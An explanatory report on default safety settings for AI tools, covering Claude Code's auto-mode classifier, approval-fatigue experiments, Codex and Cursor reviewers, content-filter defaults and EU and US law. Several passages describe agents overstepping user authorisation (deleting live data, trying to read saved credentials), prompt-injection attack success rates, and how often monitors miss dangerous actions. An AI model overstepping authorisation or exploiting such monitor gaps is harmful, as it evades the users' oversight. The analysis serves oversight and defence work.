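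Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that these experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in. That may catch an agent that is slowly going wrong, but not a deletion that takes a second. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), so many interruptions probably had little to do with safety.

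### What replaced the prompts

In *auto mode*, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether an action may run. It receives the user's messages and the action Claude proposes. Anthropic leaves out Claude's explanations so that they cannot influence the decision. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

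In *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, a programmer writing as timwei (2026) describes an ordinary case of the classifier blocking Claude. Claude had failed to upload a draft to the code-hosting site GitHub and tried to look through the login details saved on the computer to find out why. The classifier blocked this, so Claude gave timwei two commands to run by hand, which solved the problem.

| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode in Claude Code |
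|---|---|
| 24 March | Preview on the Team plan, for users who choose it |
| 10 July | Available to all users |
| 14 August | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
| 25 September | Default on every plan, according to timwei |

The August change applied to people who had never chosen a mode. They saw a notice, and their new sessions started in auto mode. People who had saved a different mode kept it. The September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that Claude Code showed some of them a one-time offer to switch and left the setting alone if they declined. Nothing changed for teams whose administrator had set a mode.

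Because the change left people's choices alone, the new default did not reach many of the users with the least protection. Those who had saved the bypass mode, or who selected it at each launch, stayed in it unless they decided to switch. Anthropic does not seem to have published how many users accepted the offer, or how many of those it moved went back to the prompts.

For users it switched to auto mode, the change could make the checks stricter or looser. Auto mode ignores rules that allow almost any command, so users who had forgotten writing such a rule now had a classifier checking those commands. Users who had been reading every prompt, however, lost the chance to refuse. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. These users can bring back the prompts with a keyboard shortcut, which is much easier than unblocking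 an Office macro, but they need to know that they have a reason to do so.

Anthropic left large organisations until later to give their administrators time to review the change. In August, auto mode was still optional for customers on the Enterprise plan, those who pay by usage, and those who use Claude through a cloud platform. Enterprise administrators could already make it their organisation's default.

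Anthropic also stopped charging individual and team customers for the classifier a week before the default changed, and planned to do the same for its other customers. Otherwise, customers would have had to pay for a guardrail they hadn't asked for, which would have given them a reason to turn it off.

By late November, *Choose a permission mode* listed auto mode as the starting mode on every plan and cloud provider for people using a recent version in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Unattended runs started by a script still begin in the old mode, as do sessions with older models that auto mode does not support. Administrators can remove auto mode. If Anthropic's server returns no verdict on an action it should have reviewed, Claude Code blocks the action, so this check fails closed, unlike Azure's content filter.

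### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for the change is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. They did coding tasks with the agent and knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm.

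The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
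| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Keeping these testers as a second check would therefore have added almost nothing, and they would still have had to answer all the prompts.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, though those who got that far may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about 83% even near the start. Showing people fewer prompts might help, but this evidence suggests they would still miss most dangerous commands.

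The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Some may have assumed that commands could do no damage in a study environment. Programmers with access to their employer's customer database might be more careful, so 13.6% could be too low for them. On the other hand, people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them.

The experiment also did not measure false positives, the commands that the check blocked wrongly. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without the false positive rate. The closest figures for that rate come from Anthropic's tests in March of an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier first runs a quick filter that errs towards blocking, then reviews more slowly whatever the filter flags.

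| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overstepping missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The harmless actions came from a set of 10,000 that Anthropic's staff had run. "Overstepping" means Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic had only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate for both stages together could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

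Anthropic could have shipped the quick filter alone, which would have missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked about 20 times as many harmless ones. More users would then presumably have gone back to bypassing the checks.

The testers' results also show roughly how much depends on the people the new default did not reach. Suppose that real users catch as few dangerous commands as the testers did, that these commands are spread evenly over sessions, and that a quarter of sessions bypass the checks. The old default would then stop about 10% of dangerous commands (75% × 13.6%), and fewer after accounting for users' own rules. Auto mode would stop about 67% if it ran in the three-quarters of sessions that don't bypass them. It would stop another 22 percentage points only if the users who bypass the checks chose to switch to it.

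### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. It took sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0 to 10, with 7 for harm such as deleting rows from a live database.

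Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every severity level it tested.

Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves real work, but it is weaker evidence about cause because users chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised them in March not to rely on auto mode in place of careful review for high-stakes systems, so the manual sessions may have included more work that could cause severe harm. The bias could also run the other way, since people tend to give an agent longer tasks when it doesn't keep stopping, and more can go wrong in a longer session.

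Comparing only flagged sessions can also mislead, because the two modes may be flagged at different rates. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions but 3,000 auto sessions, perhaps because a blocked action draws attention to a session. Harmful sessions would then number 63 in manual mode (6.3% of 1,000) and 72 in auto mode (2.4% of 3,000). Auto mode would look much safer among flagged sessions but be slightly worse overall. These flag rates are invented, and Anthropic did not give the real ones.

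The grading may favour auto mode too. If the model that graded the sessions has the same blind spots as the classifier, it will overlook some of the harm that the classifier let through. People could check this by grading a sample of the sessions themselves.

Auto mode is fairly likely to be safer than prompts for the average user, because the experiment and the session data both support that conclusion and have different weaknesses. Neither gives a good estimate of how much safer it is, and neither tested a programmer who reads every prompt on a system they know well. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

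### Tests against deliberate attacks

The case for auto mode also depends on how well it handles attackers who plant instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic hired two outside organisations to test this. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that the classifier missed, and Anthropic used them to improve it. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of these attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement was not limited to known examples.

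Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without approvals or review | Attacks that succeeded with automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic emphasises the zero, but auto mode contributed little to it, because Claude resisted almost every attack even without auto mode. Codex's review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. As with content filters, the guardrail's benefit depended on how well the model behaved on its own. The tests used the versions available in mid-July, and OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

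In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of the results on attacks. Willison prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm.

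### Defaults in Codex and Cursor

The default in Codex is closer to Willison's preference. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026, Codex runs commands in a *sandbox*, a restricted area that the operating system enforces. By default, the agent can change files only in the current project and temporary folders, and its commands have no network access. It works without asking inside those limits but needs approval to go beyond them, which it requests from the user by default.

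Codex users who found approval requests tedious had the same temptation as Claude Code users. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that users previously had to choose between frequent approvals and a "Full Access" mode with little oversight. In April, OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a second agent answers the requests. If this reviewer fails or takes too long, the action does not run. OpenAI described Auto-review as a safer default for coding agents, but still had it off by default in May.

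By June, Cursor had gone further, turning on its version of Auto-review by default for new users, according to Gomes and McPeak, who work there. Existing users have to enable it in the settings. Many commands never reach the classifier because a sandbox or a list of permitted commands already covers them. Unlike Anthropic's, Cursor's classifier can open files in the project before it decides. Users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in this mode. Gomes and McPeak describe testing the classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from the company's own work, plus invented dangerous cases, but they give no error rates, so it is unclear whether it misses more or less than Anthropic's.

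| | Claude Code, November 2026 | Codex, May 2026 | Cursor desktop app, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading files and editing them inside the project | Reading files; edits and commands inside the sandbox | Actions that a sandbox or permitted list covers |
| Who reviews other actions by default | A classifier | The user | A classifier, for new users |
| Existing users who had chosen nothing | Moved to the classifier | Stayed with prompts | Stayed on their old setting |

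Codex's default depends less on human or automated judgement, because a command without network access can't send files to a stranger even if nobody reviews it. The sandbox is less useful when the task needs the network, for example to install a package or update a website. Codex then asks the user, who may by then be approving requests as carelessly as Anthropic's testers did. Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands, but users have to turn it on.

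## Should vendors be required to ship safe defaults?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor each decided how much their coding agents may do without asking permission, and the cloud companies decided whether their content filters start on or off. The law left most of these decisions to them. The argument for a legal duty is that if deployers keep whatever the vendor ships, the vendor is in effect configuring their safety, whether or not it accepts that role.

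### Why vendors leave protections off

Google keeps its extra filters off by default because of its models' "inherent safety", and says the models' own behaviour covers most uses. This argument has merit because a filter's false positives do not fall when the model improves. In the earlier example of a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, the mild filter catches 70% of the harmful requests and blocks 4,995 harmless ones. The table shows what happens if the model refuses more of the harmful requests on its own.

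| Harmful requests the model refuses by itself | Harmful answers the filter prevents | Harmless requests blocked for each answer prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 700 | About 7 |
| 90% | 70 | About 71 |
| 99% | 7 | About 714 |

The actual tradeoff may be worse. Prompts that get past a well-trained model are often disguised, so the filter might catch fewer than 70% of them.

But "most uses" is a weak standard for safety, since a chatbot that behaves well for 999 customers can still seriously harm the next one. The argument also gives Google a reason not to block replies by default, but no reason to stop rating them, as it did when it replaced "Block none" with "Off". The cost of running the classifier might explain the change, but Google does not give that as its reason.

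Vendors also point to the variety of uses. Google gives the example of a studio writing video game dialogue, which may want to allow more content that the classifier rates as dangerous. Filters also add a delay, though most specialised filters took only about 0.2 seconds in Waibl and colleagues' tests.

Cost only partly explains why protections go unused. In December 2024, AWS cut the price of Bedrock's content filters to 15 cents per 1,000 text units, each of up to 1,000 characters. If the garden chain's chatbot handled a million short questions a month, filtering every question and reply would cost about $300. Free protections often go unused too. Google Cloud's jailbreak classifier is free but off by default, and hardly any of Microsoft's customers adopted the extra sign-in check when it became free.

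Price matters more when a vendor turns on a protection for everyone, which is presumably why Anthropic first made auto mode's classifier free for the affected customers.

Sometimes better protection requires a decision that the vendor cannot make for the customer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) describes a "Standard" tier that handles misspelled words better, defends better against prompt attacks and supports up to 60 languages. To get it, customers must opt in to cross-region inference, which lets AWS process their requests in data centres outside the region they picked. AWS could hardly choose that for a hospital whose contracts require patient data to stay in one country. But a shop with no such contracts also stays on the weaker tier until someone there learns about the better one.

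### The secure-by-default argument

The best-known case for safe defaults comes from government security agencies. In April 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners published guidance for software makers. CISA released a longer edition, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, in October with partners from a dozen other countries. The agencies call a product *secure by default* if it resists common attacks as delivered, at no extra charge. They think the price of software should include activity logs and single sign-on, just as the price of a new car includes seatbelts.

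The agencies' main argument is that a vendor can change a risky setting once, while shipping it leaves every customer to find it, understand it and change it, often with an overworked IT department or none. Vendors have traditionally published a *hardening guide* instead, a list of steps that make the product safer. According to the agencies, many customers never learn that the guide exists, and those who do may need expert knowledge or have to write code to follow it. Attackers can also use the guide as a list of weaknesses to look for.

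The agencies want vendors to replace these with *loosening guides*. The product starts in its safe configuration, and the guide lists in plain language the settings a customer might relax and the risk of each change. Senior executives would then decide whether to accept that risk. A psychiatric clinic might learn from a content filter's loosening guide how many fewer harmful messages about self-harm the filter catches at "high" than at "medium". The vendor would have to measure that difference first, which would be useful in itself.

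The agencies also recommend that vendors monitor how customers configure the product after delivery and repeatedly warn administrators about unsafe settings, as a car chimes when someone has not buckled up. They recognise that too many alerts cause fatigue, and the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts suggests that this is a serious limit. The agencies want vendors to say after a break-in whether an unused protection would have prevented it, and to consider making that protection the default. Snowflake made multifactor authentication the default for new accounts a few months after the 2024 thefts.

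The agencies say their principles apply to makers of AI systems and models. But they use "safety" to mean protection from malicious cyber activity, so a filter for hateful text falls outside their main concern. Their demand for protections at no extra charge applies easily to content filters, but their advice to ship the most secure setting does not. More security is usually safer, even if it is inconvenient, whereas a stricter filter can do harm, for example by refusing to answer a frightened person who asks what suicide is.

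### What became of the programme

CISA promoted these ideas through a voluntary campaign called Secure by Design. Software makers could sign its *Secure by Design Pledge*, agreeing to make a good-faith effort over one year on goals in areas such as multifactor authentication, default passwords and patching. CISA asks signatories to document their progress publicly, but the pledge is not legally binding. More than 250 companies signed, which Cybersecurity Dive calls the programme's biggest accomplishment. It is a modest one, because signing does not show that a company changed any default.

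The campaign's leaders soon left CISA. Jack Cable left in January 2025, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their resignations that April, during wider cuts at the agency. By then about 300 companies had signed (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA officials who lead Secure by Design initiative resign*, 2025). CyberScoop reported that Lord and Zabierek gave no reason for leaving. They took the work to a non-profit (MeriTalk, *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST*) and launched their own organisation in November 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

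CISA's October 2026 strategy still includes guidance on software security, but as one of a dozen goals (Starks, 2026, *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*). Critics say budget cuts have left the agency too short of staff for much of what it plans. A vendor that ignores its pledge today therefore risks little more than embarrassment.

### Europe's secure-by-default law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes part of this advice a legal duty. Companies that sell "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or network, must deliver them "with a secure by default configuration". Customers must also be able to reset a product to its original state. The only exception specific to this rule is for a product tailored to one business customer, if the manufacturer and customer agree to different terms.

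The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in full from 11 December 2027, according to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?*. Duties to report attacks and serious incidents began on 11 September 2026.

The Act requires manufacturers to enable automatic security updates by default, where appropriate, and to give users a clear and easy way to opt out. Manufacturers must also explain how to turn the updates off and how changes to the product can affect the security of data, and if they do this well, the instructions will be close to a guide to loosening the defaults.

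The Act does not define "secure by default", and the requirement depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, which gives manufacturers limited discretion. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises non-binding guidance from July 2026, in which the European Commission says that manufacturers must judge whether security is adequate for the risks, not whether the remaining risk suits their budget or commercial strategy.

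The larger limit is that the Act generally does not treat software as a product if it runs on the vendor's servers and customers only access it. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives the Commission's example that an app installed on a phone is a product, while a web application used only in a browser normally is not. The content filters on Azure, Bedrock and Google Cloud run on the vendors' servers, so the Act would usually not cover them when they are sold as a cloud service.

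Remote software counts as part of an installed product if the product's manufacturer developed it, or had it developed, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The Google servers behind a chatbot app that Google offers for phones are therefore probably part of the product. If the garden chain offers an app that calls the same Google model, those servers are probably not part of the chain's product, because the chain did not develop the service. The same model and filter could be covered by the Act in one case but not the other. A separate EU directive on network security covers most larger cloud providers, but it concerns how they manage their own security risks, not the defaults they give customers.

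The Act's duty to ship secure defaults is a better fit for software that people install themselves. Ollama's official Docker version accepts connections from any network and has no login, which is hard to reconcile with that duty. The Act exempts free open-source software that its maker does not monetise, but according to Orrick, a maker can monetise free software indirectly by using it to sell something else.

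Coding agents are a harder case. Claude Code runs on the programmer's computer, so it probably counts as a product, and the Act requires products to protect data and programs from changes "not authorised by the user". One could argue that an agent which deletes a folder without permission breaches this requirement, and that the law will therefore govern its approval default from December 2027, or that the user authorised the agent by starting it in that mode. Neither reading would cover a chatbot that explains how to poison a dog, because that threatens nobody's data or computer.

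### Rules that reach harmful content

The EU's AI Act covers what AI systems do to people, but few of its main duties fall on guardrail vendors. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the Act's two main roles as "providers", who develop AI systems, and "deployers", who use them. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must manage its risks, make human oversight possible and supply instructions. The deployer must follow the instructions and monitor the system.

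Under the EU AI Act, a company that builds a hiring tool on a rented model and puts it into use under its own name is usually both the tool's provider and its deployer, and has the duties of both. The content filter's vendor is a supplier and must agree in writing what information and technical help it will give. The provider may well need a filter to control a risk, but the Act does not set the filter's default. An ordinary shop chatbot is not high-risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but these duties do not set a default for customers' filters either.

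The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, has also delayed the high-risk duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards before the duties apply.

The same amendment added two bans that plainly concern content. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, since 2 December 2026 nobody in the EU may sell or use AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or material that depicts child sexual abuse. A vendor whose general image model could produce such pictures has a strong reason to build in a block that customers cannot remove. That block would be a fixed setting rather than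 a default, and it would not affect any other category of content.

British and European standards for AI focus on attacks. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and addresses risks such as tampering with training data and indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the AI will read. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a standard from a European telecommunications body, treats AI security as part of cybersecurity. It builds on the British code, which the government plans to update to match it, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026). These documents are relevant to guardrails such as Microsoft's filter for hidden instructions, which has been off by default, but not to its filter for hate.

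California's Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, sets a default for companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship or emotional support. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The law does not set a default for content filters, but it requires operators to have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm for users of any age, and to take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images for known minors.

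These duties fall on the company that runs the chatbot. If it builds on a model that ships with its filters turned off, it has to add the protection itself. Chatbots that only do customer service are exempt, so the law would not apply to the garden chain's chatbot, even if teenagers use it.

| Rule | Legal force | Harmful content | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding from 11 December 2027 | No | Yes, including defaults |
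| AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products | Only where it is a risk of the particular system | Yes |
| AI Act, new bans | Binding since 2 December 2026 | Intimate images without consent, child abuse material | No |
| British code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | No | Yes |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Self-harm, and sexual content for known minors | No |

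None of these rules would require Google to turn its adjustable filters back on for the garden chain, or AWS to attach a guardrail to the chain's chatbot.

### One setting for a clinic and a game

One objection to a law requiring safe defaults is that no single threshold suits every product. A psychiatric clinic has to write about self-harm, a game studio may want characters who threaten each other, and a homework helper for ten-year-olds should allow neither. This is a strong objection to a fixed setting but a weaker one to a default, which customers can change. Müller's transcription tool ran into trouble because Microsoft would not let an ordinary customer switch off the self-harm filter. If a settings page had allowed it, dealing with the default would have taken the developer an afternoon.

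Deployers notice a filter that is too strict much sooner than one that is too loose. A vendor that is unsure how strict to make a default should therefore lean strict, because customers will report a filter that blocks too much.

Defaults should be strict only up to a point, because people who override a strict default often loosen it more than they need to. A clinic that needs to relax only one category may turn off all of them. Many Claude Code users who tired of the approval prompts wrote rules broad enough to let any shell command run. Vendors can reduce this by letting customers loosen one category at a time and by making the next looser setting easier to reach than "off".

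Supporters of mandates can cite Microsoft's sign-in check, a strict default that more than 94% of existing customers kept. But legitimate users can pass that check, while a filter blocks some of them. Lakera's default policy blocked one in five harmless prompts in Waibl and colleagues' test. If a law had required Lakera to ship that policy, many deployers would presumably have removed it, some of them permanently.

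Lawmakers would also struggle to write the rule. They could not simply require a "medium" setting, because "medium" means different things in different products. If they required only that some filter be on, a vendor could comply with one that catches very little, such as ShieldGemma 2B, which caught 18% of harmful prompts in the same test. Customers would like such a filter because it would rarely get in their way. A rule that set a minimum catch rate would need an official test, but filters' scores vary widely between tests, and vendors would tune their filters to the official one.

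### Who is better placed to decide?

Opponents of mandates say that deployers know their users, while supporters say that passive deployers will not configure anything. Each side is right about some companies. The garden chain knows that many of its customers own dogs, but that knowledge protects nobody if the chain never opens the safety settings. A safe default helps the chain, and a well-informed deployer only has to override it. This is trivial if the override is a toggle, but the opponents' objection becomes serious if it is an application that Microsoft may reject. Much of the dispute over mandatory defaults is therefore about how hard they should be to override.

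When an attacker gets past a filter at one company, the vendor can use what it learns to improve the filter for thousands of others, while a clinic can study only its own records. CISA and its partners similarly argue that security investments by a few manufacturers benefit all of their customers. This supports making vendors responsible for a filter's quality more clearly than it supports letting them choose its threshold, because the right threshold depends on the deployer's users.

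Vendors also get lopsided feedback. Customers complain when a filter blocks them and may move to a competitor, but a person harmed because a chatbot helped somebody else may never learn which vendor supplied the model, let alone how the filter was set. A vendor that responds only to the complaints it receives will therefore drift towards looser settings, even if nobody there intends it. Competition adds to the pressure, since a vendor that is the only one to turn its filter on gets all the complaints. A rule that binds every vendor would remove that disadvantage among companies the law can reach, but it would do little about models that people download and run at home.

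The case for a mandate is strongest where a protection rarely interferes with legitimate use and nearly everyone agrees on the safer setting. Examples are a login on a model server and the access check that Microsoft left off by default in Power Apps. The case is much weaker for filters on broad categories such as harassment or dangerous content, because the right threshold depends on the application and the classifiers make many mistakes. A law could still require vendors to ship those filters in a mode that records what they flag without blocking it. The main expense would be computing. Deployers would learn what their chatbots produce without customers losing answers to false positives, but the requirement would prevent harm only if somebody looked at the results.

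### Forced choice

Vendors could also ship no default and make every deployer choose. AWS does something like this in Bedrock, where it tells customers who create a guardrail to pick a level for each category of harm. In the organ donation experiment that White and colleagues describe, people who had to decide chose to donate almost as often as people whose default was to donate.

The first section's invented numbers can illustrate what forced choice could achieve. Average harm was 43 per million requests with the filter off by default and about 21 with it on by default. If every passive deployer had to choose and four in five switched the filter on, average harm would be about 23. If only half did, it would be about 31. The benefit of forced choice therefore depends on what deployers pick when they have given the matter little thought. Deployers who choose for themselves may also be less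 likely to remove the filter later, an advantage this calculation leaves out.

Requiring an explicit choice would work less well for software than for organ donation, because programmers often set up a chatbot in code rather than on a form. Suppose the Gemini API rejected every request that did not specify safety settings. The programmer would see an error message, search for the fix and paste in whatever the first sample contained, or a coding assistant would fill in the values. Whoever wrote the sample would then, in effect, set the default. Similarly, when the hospital in Memphis removed its default of 20 tablets, surgical trainees went on prescribing about as many as before.

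### Defaults by type of use

A vendor could instead ask deployers one easy question, what the application is for, and set the filters accordingly. CISA and its partners suggest templates of this kind, such as low, medium and high security, although they admit that three levels may be too simple. Templates named after uses would probably work better than levels of strictness, because "low" often means different things in different products. A shop could get medium filters in every category, a clinic the same filters with self-harm loosened, and a service for children the strictest settings throughout.

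This answers the objection about the clinic and the game better than any single default can. It also gives passive deployers something close to a suitable configuration with one click. But people may give the wrong answer, by accident or on purpose. A company that wants looser filters could call its chatbot a game. Applications also change, so a tool that began as an internal experiment may end up serving the public while still running on the "experiment" template. A vendor could catch some of these cases by asking again when traffic grows sharply.

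### Disclosure

Disclosure would supply facts that the debate lacks without forcing anyone to change a setting. CISA and its partners ask manufacturers to publish anonymised data on how well their protections work in practice, and suggest that they share how many customers use strong sign-in checks. Microsoft has published such data for multifactor authentication, but no vendor seems to have done so for content filters. A legal duty to report how many applications keep each default, and the filter's error rates at that setting, would be far easier to write than a duty to meet a threshold.

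Large customers could act on the information. CISA and its partners want buyers to ask vendors about their defaults before signing a contract, and the Cyber Resilience Act lets public bodies demand stricter security than the law requires. A hospital group or a ministry might persuade a vendor to change a default, which would also benefit small deployers. The garden chain probably would not read the figures itself. Disclosure aimed at the chatbot's users would probably help less, because few people with a question about slug pellets will read about the shop's filter settings first.

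### Liability

Legislators could instead decide who is liable when a chatbot causes harm, and leave vendors and deployers to work out how to prevent it, including which settings to use. But vendors and deployers often both contribute to the harm. In the Power Apps leaks, customers published the data and Microsoft left the access check off. If only deployers are liable, vendors have less reason to improve a default, and a small deployer may be unable to pay for the harm. If only vendors are liable, they may make every filter strict and hard to change, which would hurt the clinic.

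Courts could ask whether a different default would have prevented the harm, and whether the deployer had reason to know that the setting was unsuitable. European courts will have some occasion to do so under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including cloud software, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people can claim without proving negligence, but they must show that the product was defective. The directive leaves open whether a chatbot is defective because its vendor shipped a filter switched off. Even if that were settled, victims would often struggle to prove that a chatbot's reply caused their injury.

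Microsoft already has a private arrangement that avoids some of these problems. Its copyright commitment protects customers against certain claims over what its models produce, as long as they keep particular filters on. Customers who turn those filters off bear the risk themselves. Vendors could offer the same terms for other harms if customers keep the default filter on. Deployers would then have a financial reason to think before loosening the filter, and vendors would have a financial reason to make sure it works.
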